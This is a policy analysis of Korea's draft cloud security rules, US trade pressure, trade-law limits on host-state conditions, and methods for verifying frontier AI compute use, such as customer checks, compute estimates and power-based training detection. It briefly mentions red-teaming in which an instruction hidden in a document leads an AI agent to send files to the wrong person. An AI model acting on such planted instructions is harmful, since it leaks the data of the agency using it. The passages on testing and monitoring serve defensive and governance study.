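*[단독]국정원, 클라우드 보안 개정…해외 CSP 공공 진입 문턱 낮춘다* (최, 2026) first reported the NIS's draft revision of the National Cloud Computing Security Guidelines on 2 September. The draft treats the two planes of a cloud differently.

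The data plane must stay in Korea and be physically separate from private customers' systems, while the control plane needs only logical separation. A provider could therefore run one control plane from abroad for both a Korean ministry and a bank in Texas. In the version the NIS presented on 17 September, operating staff may also be abroad, provided that "cyber security activities" remain possible. The published accounts do not define this phrase.

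The draft also opens the other two requirements to international products. Providers could use equipment with foreign Common Criteria certificates, and they could use encryption certified to international standards such as the AES cipher as well as modules from the Korean program.

Together these changes would remove most of the barriers that kept American clouds at the low grade. Their providers could leave their control planes, staff and products largely unchanged, and would mainly have to reserve hardware in their Korean regions for public bodies.

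Press coverage of the NIS's presentation leaves unclear which classes of data the new standards cover. According to 방's first article, the standards change only for the medium grade, now the sensitive class. A second article on the same event, 방 (2026), *국정원 추진 9대 사이버보안 정책...AI방어팀 세계 첫 구축*, applies the new rules on location, equipment and encryption to open data as well. The second version makes more sense, because it would be odd to let a provider manage sensitive data from abroad but not open data.

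It is also unclear what counts as physical separation. 최 describes the old principle for data as unchanged, while the NIS refers to building data systems on hardware reserved for public bodies. A row of reserved servers in a shared hall might satisfy the NIS's wording, but a stricter assessor might expect a separate room with its own network equipment, which would cost considerably more.

The NIS does not appear to have finalized the guideline. In April the government planned to revise it by the end of June. The draft went to ministries in August, and 최 wrote in early September that the final text could come out that month. On 17 September the NIS was still collecting comments, and 최's column of 21 November still describes openness and protection as goals the government has to reconcile. The new regime is due in the second half of 2027, so the rules described here may change before they take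 effect.

### Who answers for a control plane abroad

Korean providers object most to the foreign control plane. They say they want every provider to meet the same requirements and don't oppose the entry of foreign clouds. 한 (2026), in *공공 클라우드 외산 문턱 낮아지나…국내업계 "역차별 없어야"*, quotes several of them anonymously. One complains that the government set a standard, Korean companies prepared for it, and the government now wants to change it to suit the companies that didn't.

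Korean cloud companies have already paid to build separate zones for public bodies, with their own management systems, security equipment and staff. American rivals could now serve the same customers at a lower cost from their existing control planes. Under the new rules, the Korean companies could reuse much of their hardware, but they might have to redesign their systems, move customers and go through verification again.

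The complaint that the rules are unequal is only partly convincing. The reported draft does not reserve the lighter requirements for foreign companies. Naver could also merge the control planes for its public and private customers, which might save it money. But Korean providers would lose the advantage they gained by meeting stricter requirements early. The government has reduced this loss by honoring existing certificates, and could reduce it further by verifying only what has changed, as the providers ask.

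Their other argument, about security, is stronger. If an error in a permissions system in Oregon locked officials in Sejong, Korea's administrative capital, out of their servers, the data would be intact in Seoul, but nobody in Korea could restore access or see what went wrong. The ministry or the NIS could question a Korean provider's engineers and examine its machines after such a failure, whereas an American provider might send a summary weeks later. One company representative told 한 that the government should find out whether it could investigate foreign providers as thoroughly as it has investigated Korean ones.

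Providers also want to know what information would go abroad. A control plane holds the agency's account names, network settings and a description of its servers. These aren't the agency's data in the ordinary sense, but they would be very useful to an attacker. With online software, the system that manages the service may also hold information about what users do in it. The draft puts logs in the sensitive class, whose data has to stay in Korea. If that includes the control plane's own logs, a provider running it from abroad would have to keep them in Korea and perhaps stop engineers from copying them elsewhere. The NIS will have to settle this before providers can design their systems.

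The case for opening public-sector work to foreign clouds is that they could supply capacity and newer tools. The government wants to move its systems out of its own data centers after the Daejeon fire, and its agencies want AI services that require far more computing than they own. Opening would also ease a trade dispute with the United States, which has long pressed Korea to relax these rules.

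Korean providers accept that logical separation can be secure, so their objection is to control from abroad. But a control plane that serves customers worldwide also has technical advantages, because large teams monitor it and it receives fixes quickly. A small copy built for one country might get less attention, although it would also be less exposed to failures that begin elsewhere.

The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the NIS can make "cyber security activities" an enforceable condition. It could require a provider to keep a current copy of control-plane logs in Korea, name a local officer who can order an engineer abroad to act, and let investigators question staff within a set number of hours. It could test these arrangements before granting verification. The law of a foreign provider's home country might still restrict what the provider can hand over. The NIS could then withdraw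 the verification, which would hurt a provider with many public contracts, but investigators still wouldn't have the missing evidence.

Control-plane records could also help a state notice large AI training runs. Korea's existing rule has never given the government such records for private customers, because it applies only to the part of a cloud that serves public bodies. But the rule did establish that a host country could insist on having a control plane within reach of its own investigators. The draft would replace that requirement with a promise of cooperation.

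### Separate GPUs for public AI

The draft's division into planes leaves it unclear where graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, belong. They appear to belong to the data plane because they process data. If so, a provider would have to reserve GPUs for public bodies whenever sensitive data is involved. 이데일리's *GPU까지 물리분리?* (2026) reports that providers and experts disagree about the plan and that Korean and foreign providers are asking for different things.

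The obvious objection is cost, because reserving a cluster of AI chips for public bodies wastes far more money than reserving an ordinary server for a small agency. If a ministry uses 64 GPUs for eight hours a day and nobody else may use them, they sit idle two-thirds of the time. Several agencies could share the cluster, since the rule separates public bodies from private customers but not from each other. Sharing would reduce the idle time only if the agencies needed the cluster at different hours, and civil servants mostly work the same hours.

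The security argument for reserving GPUs for public bodies is that a GPU holds an agency's information in its memory while processing it. A flaw in the software that divides a chip among customers, or a failure to clear the memory between customers, could expose that information. Providers could reduce this risk by giving an agency whole machines for a period and wiping them before anyone else uses them. But a literal reading of the draft would exclude this arrangement, because the machines would not be reserved for public bodies.

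At a meeting of their industry association on 26 August, Korean providers asked the NIS to set out requirements for each component of AI infrastructure (한, 2026, *국가 클라우드 보안 개편에 업계 '촉각'*). They fear that otherwise agencies, assessors and providers will each read the rules differently, and that a company may build a service that later fails verification. They also asked for a consultation step early in development, similar to the one Japan's ministries offer operators before they file a plan.

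Where outside models would have to run is just as uncertain. Many AI services send a user's text over the internet to a developer's model and return the answer. Suppose a tax office wants a foreign company's model to summarize taxpayers' files, which contain names and registration numbers. If the GPUs that process the files are part of the data plane, the tax office could not use the developer's ordinary service in another country. The developer or a cloud provider would have to load a copy of the model onto reserved machines in Korea.

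This would be the only case in which the Korean scheme applied directly to a frontier model. The verified cloud's access controls and encryption would help protect that copy of the weights from theft, even though the NIS imposed them to protect taxpayers. The requirements would cover only the reserved machines, not any in the next hall on which the developer ran the same model for private customers.

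Companies are building GPU clouds for the public sector without waiting for an answer. Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT company, launched a rental service with recent Nvidia chips in March, according to Bizhankook. The company has presented a plan for public AI that connects its partnership center in Daegu with a data center in Dongtan and the National AI Computing Center in Haenam. Any GPU service that gets a CSAP certificate before the changeover can keep using it until it expires. A strict rule should have little effect on a service certified at the medium grade, because that grade already requires physical separation of everything.

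### AI services that need no verification

The draft would also exempt some services from cloud verification altogether. 방's first article lists four kinds:

- subscriptions to commercial generative AI, Korean or foreign, that handle only public information, and services built on them;
- clouds that come with special equipment, such as a medical robot arm or a robot dog for patrols;
- services that an agency can't avoid using for an international conference or a research partnership;
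- services for teaching, research or experiments at educational and research institutions, if they have no connection to the institution's network.

The exemption for generative AI is reasonable if the aim is to protect data. An official who asks a chatbot to translate a published law reveals nothing, so verifying an entire foreign cloud for that purpose would make little sense. But a sale to government is what usually triggers the scheme, and the exemption matters a great deal for AI governance because it would let a foreign developer sell its most capable model to many Korean ministries without meeting the scheme's requirements, as long as the ministries used the model only for public information.

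Whether a model needs a verified cloud depends on the data it processes, not on its abilities. A weak model that processes patients' records would need one, while a far stronger model that processes newspapers would not.

### The NIS as an evaluator of AI

The NIS, which will verify clouds, is also learning to test AI systems through a program described in 방's second September article. It set up a National AI Security Center in February 2025. In the first half of 2026, it studied how about 290 public bodies use and protect AI. It then chose 17 agencies from those that had asked for a security check and is now red-teaming their systems (deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses).

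The NIS promised two documents for December 2026, one explaining how agencies can red-team their own AI systems and the other setting out the security measures they must take. A test environment for public bodies and ethical hackers is due in 2027, and a scheme for checking the supply chain of AI systems is due in 2028. The NIS also intends to extend its safety evaluations from language models to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools and accounts instead of only answering questions.

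Most of this work protects the agency that uses the AI. A tester might try to make a ministry's chatbot reveal personal records, or hide an instruction in a document so that an AI agent sends files to the wrong person. These are failures of a particular installation, and another agency could pass using the same model with different safeguards.

Under the program, the NIS also plans to work with Korea's AI Safety Institute to build a database of threats involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and national security, and a system for evaluating AI in those areas. These evaluations would test what a model could help someone do to other people, wherever it runs. A host state would want much the same information about a frontier model in one of its data centers.

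The NIS will also post threat assessments of open-source models on an information-sharing system that public bodies can consult. Open models are easier to assess because anyone can download the weights and test them. The NIS could test the public version of a closed model through an ordinary account, but a thorough evaluation may require the developer to provide a version without the usual safeguards, or information about the model's training. An American company may hesitate to give these to a foreign intelligence service. It might be more willing to work with the AI Safety Institute, and the NIS could supply the knowledge of weapons and attacks that a civilian institute lacks.

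Both tasks would be easier to combine if one agency handled them, but the reported plans don't combine them. The cloud draft covers separation, location, encryption and equipment, and a provider can meet these requirements without anyone evaluating the models on its machines. The NIS could add such an evaluation for AI services sold to public bodies, and its 2028 supply-chain scheme would be a good opportunity to do so. The NIS has leverage over clouds because it decides what the government may buy, so a duty on a developer with no public customers would need another legal basis, such as Korea's AI Basic Act.

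## Trade rules and American pressure on hosts' conditions

South Korea's draft rules would give American cloud providers much of what they had wanted for years. If a rich country with strong cloud companies of its own can't keep a security condition that those providers dislike, other hosts should expect the same difficulty keeping conditions on AI. But Korea also had its own reasons to change the rules.

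### The complaints about CSAP

The US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade for the president, lists foreign trade barriers every year. Its *2024 National Trade Estimate Report on Foreign Trade Barriers* objects to CSAP's requirements on separation, location and encryption. At the time, the NIS certified encryption modules only if they were based on two Korean algorithms, ARIA and SEED. USTR accepts that both align with international standards, but complains that hardly anyone outside Korea uses them, so a foreign company has to develop a product just for Korea.

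The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents large software companies, sent USTR a longer list in February 2026. BSA's *Updated Concerns Regarding Korea's Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP)* (2026) argues that the low grade, the only one American clouds had obtained, has almost no commercial value. The low grade excludes any system that holds personal information, which Korean law defines broadly. A public university, for example, could not put its course registration system on an American cloud, because the system contains students' names.

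BSA has an obvious commercial interest, but this complaint is convincing, since few government systems contain no names. USTR's account is less reliable where it says that even the low grade requires physically separate facilities, because BSA acknowledges that Korea dropped that condition in 2023. The low grade still required providers to keep data, backups and administrative functions in Korea, according to *South Korea's Cloud Service Restrictions* (2025) by ITIF, a Washington think tank.

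The European Chamber of Commerce in Korea raised similar objections. In September 2025 it asked the government to reserve the high grade for the most sensitive agencies, such as those handling defense (MLex, 2025).

USTR's 2026 report added an AI-related complaint that in May 2025 the Korean science ministry had invited only Korean companies to bid for a contract to supply GPUs and cloud services, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026). USTR also passed on American companies' fear that the new N2SF data classes would require physical separation for most public-sector data.

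### From the first review to the draft

Korea began reviewing CSAP in August 2022, with the stated aim of opening the market to foreign providers, and introduced the three grades the following January. American officials raised the program again in June and November 2023. In September 2024 the NIS indicated that it would relax the encryption rule for grades up to medium. BSA credits this to "substantial advocacy efforts", but in February 2026 it was still waiting for a formal amendment.

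So Korea was already moving, slowly, when Donald Trump returned to office and began using tariffs to renegotiate trade. The first version of his deal with Korea did not cover digital services, according to *What the Updated U.S.-Korea Trade Terms Signal for Investors and Policymakers*, an analysis by the Korea Economic Institute in Washington. Within hours of meeting President Lee, Trump threatened tariffs on countries that regulate such services.

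The November 2025 version did cover digital services. In USTR's *The United States and Korea Agree to the Korea Strategic Trade and Investment Deal*, the two governments commit to ensure that US companies "do not face unnecessary barriers" in that area. The passage mentions network fees, platform regulation and transfers of location, reinsurance and personal data, but not cloud certification. Because the commitment covers only "unnecessary" barriers, Korea could argue that a security rule is necessary. By April 2026 the two countries had announced a framework but not signed a full agreement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of reciprocal trade agreements examined in annual trade barrier report* (2026).

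KEI's *Q1 2026 U.S.-Korea Trade, Investment, and Diplomacy Ledger* (2026) records what followed:

- **20 February.** After the Supreme Court struck down his earlier tariffs, Trump imposed a temporary 10% surcharge on imports. The head of USTR, Jamieson Greer, suggested that investigations of individual countries' digital services taxes might come next.
- **27 February.** Korea approved, with conditions, Google's request to export high-precision map data. Korea had refused such exports for years.
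- **9 March.** Korea's trade ministry denied that USTR would investigate its digital rules under Section 301, the American law that allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices.
- **11 and 12 March.** USTR opened two Section 301 investigations that included Korea. They concerned excess industrial capacity and forced labor.
- **31 March.** USTR published its 2026 report on trade barriers. KEI notes that its findings could support later Section 301 cases.

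In its letter of 25 February, sent during this sequence, BSA asked USTR to secure "enforceable commitments" on CSAP in the negotiations. It expected the planned NIS takeover to make things worse, because an intelligence agency would care less about trade obligations. The next day it also wrote to Korea's trade ministry, warning that a "voluntary" CSAP could become mandatory in practice for private buyers, according to BSA's *Korea* (2026), a summary of that filing. BSA had told USTR that this had already happened in health care, where Korea linked hospital payments to similar requirements for electronic medical records.

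*South Korea signals continued engagement after US flags data, platform concerns* (Lee, 2026) reported that the trade ministry promised to keep consulting Washington the day after USTR's report. Korea announced the single NIS verification on 20 April and the NIS's draft became public in September, so BSA had been wrong about the NIS, at least on paper.

### Pressure, demand and reform

The journalist 최 attributes the draft to trade friction with the United States and others, and to growing demand for cloud services as the country adopts AI. This is 최's judgment, but what the draft changes and what it leaves unchanged give it some support.

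Domestic reform best explains the new structure. Korean companies had long complained about going through two reviews, and officials wanted to use AI tools that the old network separation blocked. Even without a trade dispute, the government could have merged the reviews and graded data instead of systems. But it would have had little reason to let a provider run the control plane from abroad, which mostly helps companies that already have one there.

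Demand for AI capacity made concessions more attractive, especially after the Daejeon fire. But demand can't fully explain them, because Korea first responded to a GPU shortage with the tender open only to Korean companies. A government that needs computing power can buy it from foreign providers or subsidize domestic ones, and Korea has done some of both.

American pressure is the most plausible reason for the changes that specifically help foreign providers, such as permission to run the control plane from abroad. The map decision makes this more likely, since Korea relaxed another old security restriction while facing the same tariff threats. Still, neither government has published a commitment to change CSAP, and the European Chamber had noticed some easing of separation and encryption rules before the November deal. Pressure probably had more effect on how far Korea opened the control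 plane than on whether it would reform.

Korea also kept some of the requirements that BSA opposed. BSA wanted it to drop physical separation and local storage for low- and medium-grade systems, and to remove references to personal information from the grading. The draft keeps local storage, and it keeps physical separation for sensitive data, which still includes people's names. The pressure has continued, and on 2 November CCIA, another American technology association, published its *Letter to USTR on Pending Korean Legislation*.

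Australia has had less trouble. In *The Global Battle for Data Control*, the Canadian law professor Geist (2026) lists every country that USTR's 2026 report criticizes over cloud services or the location of data. Australia isn't among the more than thirty entries, although the HCF lets the government set conditions on a provider's owners. This is probably because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all hold the HCF's upper certificate. Japan is listed for a ¥72.5 billion subsidy program for AI computing that largely excludes foreign companies, and its entry doesn't mention equipment screening. American officials seem to object mainly when American companies lose sales, so a host can probably keep a demanding condition if those companies can meet it.

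### What the trade agreements require

Neither USTR's 2024 report nor BSA's letter identifies a treaty article that CSAP breaks, though the letter refers generally to Korea's obligations under its free trade agreement with the United States (KORUS) and the World Trade Organization. Complying with trade law still matters, because it gives a host a better answer to a complaint and a better claim to other countries' support.

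The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) and the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP) limit the rules governments can set on where companies keep their computers. The United States belongs to neither, but it has separate agreements with each of the three hosts. All four countries have joined the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA).

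| Agreement | Binds | Location of computers | Government purchases | Essential security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Australia, Japan | Article 14.13 bans local-computing requirements, with an exception for public policy | Outside the digital chapter under Article 14.2; Chapter 15 applies instead | Article 29.2 |
| RCEP | All three hosts | Article 12.14 contains a similar ban with wider exceptions | Outside the digital chapter under Article 12.3 | Article 12.14 lets the host decide |
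| US–Japan Digital Trade Agreement | Japan, United States | Article 12 contains the ban without a public-policy exception of its own | Outside the agreement under Article 2 | Article 4 |
| KORUS | Korea, United States | No ban; Article 15.8 asks for restraint on barriers to data flows | Chapter 17 | Article 23.2 |
| Australia–United States Free Trade Agreement | Australia, United States | No ban | Chapter 15 | Article 22.2 |
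| GPA | All three hosts, United States | No specific rule | Applies to the purchases each country lists | Article III |

Article 14.13 of the CPTPP bars a government from requiring a foreign company to "use or locate computing facilities in that Party's territory" as a condition of doing business there. A government may still impose such a requirement for a "legitimate public policy objective" if it isn't arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade, and restricts companies no more than the objective requires. A rule that every AI service sold in Australia must run on computers in Australia would breach the ban unless it met that test.

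RCEP gives governments more freedom, letting each decide for itself whether its public-policy measures are necessary. Measures that a government considers necessary for essential security "shall not be disputed by other Parties", and Article 12.17 excludes the whole digital chapter from the agreement's dispute procedure.

The security exceptions in the CPTPP and in all three American agreements cover measures that a government "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. A footnote in KORUS adds that if a government invokes the exception in a dispute, the panel must find that it applies. The WTO's exceptions are narrower. The GPA's exception covers only purchases that involve arms or are "indispensable for national security or for national defence purposes". In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel decided that it could review whether the conditions for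 a security exception existed. The United States has always denied that panels can do this.

### Certified facilities for government workloads

The digital rules in the CPTPP, RCEP and the US–Japan agreement don't prevent a host from requiring government workloads to run in certified facilities, because they exclude government procurement and information that a company processes on a government's behalf. A state can therefore require its own tax records to stay in the country without having to show that keeping them there makes them safer.

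The procurement rules still apply to many of these contracts. USTR's 2024 report puts the threshold for Korean central government purchases at $100,000 under KORUS and $182,000 under the GPA, so a ministry's $150,000 cloud contract could come under KORUS alone. KORUS doesn't cover local governments, so a city's contract could come only under the GPA.

Article IV of the GPA requires equal treatment of suppliers from member countries, and forbids treating a locally established supplier worse because of its degree of foreign ownership. Article X forbids technical specifications that create unnecessary obstacles to trade, and asks governments to use international standards where they exist. A rule about locks, guards and backup power easily meets these requirements. The HCF's requirement that "low-risk entities" own most of a provider is harder to defend, because assessors may well treat a foreign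 owner as riskier. Australia would have to show that it judges owners by their risk rather than their nationality, or rely on the exceptions in Article III. Those exceptions would be much easier to use for defense files than for routine services such as a parks department's booking system.

Korea's medium grade was vulnerable for the same reason. Requiring physical separation and local staff is reasonable for a police database, but Korea applied the requirement to much ordinary government work. The Korean encryption rule is more defensible than USTR suggests. Its algorithms follow ISO standards, so it is hard to argue that they depart from international standards, even if foreign companies rarely use them.

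### Reports on training runs

If a host required every large AI data center in its territory to report its training runs, the rule would apply to private business, so the procurement exclusion would not cover it. On an ordinary reading, the rule still wouldn't breach the location articles, because it doesn't dictate where companies put their computers. If Japan adopted it, for example, a developer could train a model in Texas and sell it in Japan without reporting anything. The CPTPP's article also acknowledges that governments may have their own requirements for "the use of computing facilities".

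A complaint would more likely concern discrimination. KORUS, the Australia–United States agreement and the CPTPP require a host to treat foreign investors no less favorably than its own in similar circumstances, subject to listed exceptions. The US–Japan agreement has no such rule for investors, and its Article 8 forbids discrimination only against digital products. A threshold based on computing power would not formally single out foreign companies, but the host would need a good explanation if the threshold covered an American tenant while a local company's cluster of the same size was exempt. At Western Downs, Australia could face complaints from two governments, because Zerra DC is from Singapore, which is a CPTPP member.

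Article 17 of the US–Japan agreement also limits what a government could require in the report. It forbids either government to demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for selling or using software. That would cover training code, but not the dates of a run, the amount of computing used or a summary of safety tests. How the rule treats model weights is unsettled. A regulator may still require access for a specific investigation or inspection, subject to safeguards against disclosure. A short routine report, with a power to investigate when something looks wrong, would therefore be less likely to breach the article than a duty to file everything.

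The certified-facility rule is the easier type of measure to defend, because governments deliberately kept their own purchases and data out of the digital trade rules. The reporting rule has no such protection, so the host would have to justify its threshold, questions and confidentiality arrangements. But if these are modest and apply equally to local companies, the rule may not need an exception at all. A well-drafted reporting rule could easily be more defensible than a badly drafted certification scheme.

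In Korea, an American company could also call a reporting duty an unnecessary barrier under the country's November 2025 commitment, which covers "laws and policies concerning digital services". Washington could threaten a tariff without first proving a breach of KORUS.

### Protection or ordinary security policy

Critics have good grounds for suspecting protectionism. Korean cloud providers dominated the public-sector market, where their largest foreign rivals could obtain only the lowest certification grade, and the science ministry's GPU tender excluded foreign companies by nationality. A ministry official told Asia Business Daily that "specific circumstances" were behind the restriction (*What the US Overlooks While Criticizing Korea's Digital Barriers*, 2026). But foreign companies can do nothing to comply with a rule that admits only domestic ones, so such a rule needs more justification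 than one about encryption.

Defenders reply that governments everywhere protect their own systems. A column in Financial News (2026) accuses USTR of disregarding Korea's security circumstances to help American firms expand. Geist criticizes the whole report for treating any measure that disadvantages American clouds as a barrier, whatever its purpose. He adds that it never mentions the CLOUD Act, although that law's reach is one reason governments want control over their data.

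The United States does many of the same things. Its Defense Department generally requires cloud contractors to keep government data on American territory. Federal agencies must use encryption modules validated under a program that the United States runs with Canada. This is similar to Korea's arrangement, except that the approved algorithms include AES, which companies use worldwide. American regulators also keep a list of equipment that they consider a security risk. In December 2025 they added foreign-made drones and critical drone components, a category broad enough to include products from allies, according to JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency. The United States is also extending its chip export controls to customers who rent chips remotely, as 한 reported in November.

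A reporting rule has an American precedent too. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above a set amount of computing, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The precedent makes it harder to argue that such a rule is inherently protectionist, though it won't persuade an administration that rejected the policy at home.

A useful test of a host's condition is whether a foreign company could comply at a reasonable cost, and whether the host would impose the same rule if all its providers were domestic. A requirement to keep police records in the country passes. A requirement that providers answer investigators after a failure also passes, since a government would want that from any company. Korea's requirement that ordinary office systems use its own encryption algorithms does poorly, since AES would have protected the data at least as well.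 A duty to report training runs would pass if Korea also applied it to Naver and SK Telecom, and asked only for information that officials had the staff to read.

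## What a condition on frontier AI compute would have to check

A host can enforce a condition only if someone can check it. A host worried about frontier AI compute might want to know who rents the machines and to be told about large training runs. It might want developers to protect model weights from theft, test models for dangerous abilities before running them, and report serious incidents. It might also want the power to suspend service.

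Much of the thinking on how to check these things goes back to Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024). *Governing Through the Cloud* proposed that compute providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and the state. Providers would secure the machines, keep records, verify what customers declare and cut off customers who break the rules.

A cloud provider already knows its customer's name and payment details, how many machines the customer rents and for how long, and how much power and network traffic those machines use. Some providers also record how heavily each chip is used. Providers don't normally look at customers' code, data or weights, and customers would object if they did. A landlord that only leases data halls sees even less, mainly the doors, the power lines and the network cables.

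### Who rents the machines

Banks must verify a customer's identity before doing business with them, and many AI proposals borrow this procedure. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes it for sellers of AI chips, but a cloud provider could follow the same steps. The seller collects the customer's registered name, address, directors, owners and intended use of the machines. It compares the names with government lists of restricted companies and searches corporate filings for hidden links. An accredited auditor later confirms that the seller did this properly.

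The paper also proposes that the government compare these files with shipment records, to catch sellers that leave out a customer they don't want to disclose. At a data center, an inspector could compare the customer files with the site's electricity use. If the customers on file account for 60 MW of a site that draws 100 MW, the provider would have to explain the other 40 MW.

Few customers rent machines on the scale of a frontier developer, so a provider can investigate each of them thoroughly. Customers who use several providers are harder to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a company refused by one provider can split its work among others, or go abroad. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers refuse unverified customers above a threshold and open their records to inspectors, but a customer can avoid this by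 staying below the threshold at each provider, unless someone adds up the totals. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Providers would then have to tell competitors about their customers, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics already consider such customer checks incompatible with privacy rules.

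The operator of a single-tenant site knows the tenant's name from the lease, but not who uses the tenant's models or whether the tenant has lent some of its machines to another developer. Only the tenant's account records would show this.

### The American rule on remote access

The United States now requires customer checks of this kind at data centers in other countries. For years it restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies but let them rent the same chips abroad. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to official opinions from 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, narrowed the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

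Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to customers from Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A customer is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is there, and the data center can be anywhere in the world. If a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator may need the license. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

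The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

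Suppose a cloud provider in Busan rents 500 H100s to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese games company. The rule covers the rental because the parent is Chinese, but at 7.9 million TPP it falls below the threshold. If the provider adds 300 more at a site in Osaka that shares work and data with Busan as one system, the two sites count together, for a total of about 12.6 million, and the provider needs a license. But if the games company rented 700 chips from each of three unconnected providers, it would apparently stay below the threshold at each one.

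To apply the rule, a provider mostly needs contracts, chip counts and ownership records. It doesn't usually have to know what its customers compute, unless it relies on the exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers use to suggest products. It then needs grounds to believe that the customer's machines are used only for such systems. It could ask for a declaration and check that the customer really is a retailer, but the customer could still use the same chips to train a language model. Even proof that the machines were training something wouldn't show whether the exemption applied, because companies train recommender systems too.

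Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security in May 2026 already applied the test of who ultimately owns the customer to companies that buy chips, and the new rule extends it to companies that rent them. A January 2026 rule on selling chips to China also made customer checks and safeguards on remote access a condition of case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

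The American rule shows that a government can get foreign data centers to examine their private customers if it controls something the data centers need. Australia, Japan and South Korea don't control the chips, but they could ask operators for the ownership files that the rule already requires them to compile. The three governments also have a reason to make sure the files are accurate, since BIS says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or tighten those countries' access to chips.

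The rule checks very little that matters for AI safety, though. An American developer passes because of where it is headquartered, regardless of what it trains or how well it tests the result.

### How large a training run is

President Biden's 2023 reporting order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and the figure remains a useful benchmark. An operation here is one addition or multiplication, and the total for a training run is a simple product:

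**Operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds**

Utilization is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend much of their time waiting for data. Take 60,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, running for 90 days at 34% utilization. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

60,000 × 10^15 × 0.34 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10^26.

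That is well over the threshold. Heim and colleagues wrote that a run of 10^26 operations would need these numbers, but about 38,000 chips would be enough.

New data centers are large enough to reach this threshold quickly. If each H100 and its share of the server draws 1.4 kilowatts, one 360 MW building at Western Downs could hold about 257,000 of them. At the same utilization, they would pass 10^26 operations in 13 days. Newer chips do more computation with the same power, so they would need less time. The 760 H100s at the American rule's threshold would need about twelve years. The BIS limit covers fairly modest customers, while the 2023 order was aimed only at the largest training runs.

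A cloud provider can fill in most of the formula from its billing records, which customers can hardly falsify. It knows the number and type of chips and the rental period. It can measure utilization if it collects readings from the chips. Otherwise, it has to assume a typical figure or estimate utilization from power use. A landlord may not know how many chips are in the hall, but can make a rough estimate from the electricity meter.

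Inspectors can count chips on site and compare serial numbers with delivery records, but they have to look closely. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment alleging that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro sent servers to China and replaced them with non-working copies, with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers, for inspectors to find. A host would worry more about undeclared chips than missing ones. Undeclared chips are harder to hide because they use power.

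The formula gives only an upper limit on the size of a training run. A customer could use the same chips for ten small runs, or to answer users' questions. Even at a third of the utilization, the building at Western Downs would pass 10^26 operations in 40 days without training anything. The host of a site that size also has to know what kind of work the machines are doing.

### Telling training from other work

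In conventional training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, exchange results and start again, often about once a second, so their power use rises and falls together. During inference, when chips answer users' requests, power use is less regular because the requests arrive at different times and vary in length. This difference affects how companies run data centers. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements from cloud data centers in which training left about 3% of the power capacity spare and inference left about 21%.

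*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested how well a monitor could use such signs. The software used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, without looking at code, data or weights. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest unfamiliar workloads, including disguised ones. The experiments used at most eight chips at a time, far fewer than a frontier run. The method also depends on tamper-proof readings, which a host couldn't assume if the developer controls the machines.

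A power meter on the cable into the building avoids that problem. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. An operator could hide most five-minute periods by varying the amount of work in each step, but a full day of readings was still enough to detect at least 87% of these disguised runs. In small-scale tests, disguised training also needed roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result.

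These are good results for a cheap instrument that reveals nothing about the model. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had published false-alarm rates for this kind of detection. Some now exist, but they come from simulations. The meter also detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm would set it off too. It may miss newer kinds of training that resemble inference.

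Numerical precision is a less useful sign of training. Training once used more precise numbers than inference, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that companies now train large models with low-precision numbers too. A monitor could more directly test for training by checking whether the weights in memory keep changing, but the paper estimates that this test would take up to three years to develop.

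None of these methods deals well with a run spread over several providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes a model trained over the internet at separate sites that exchanged results only every 38 minutes. Each provider would see a smaller job, with little traffic to connect it to the others.

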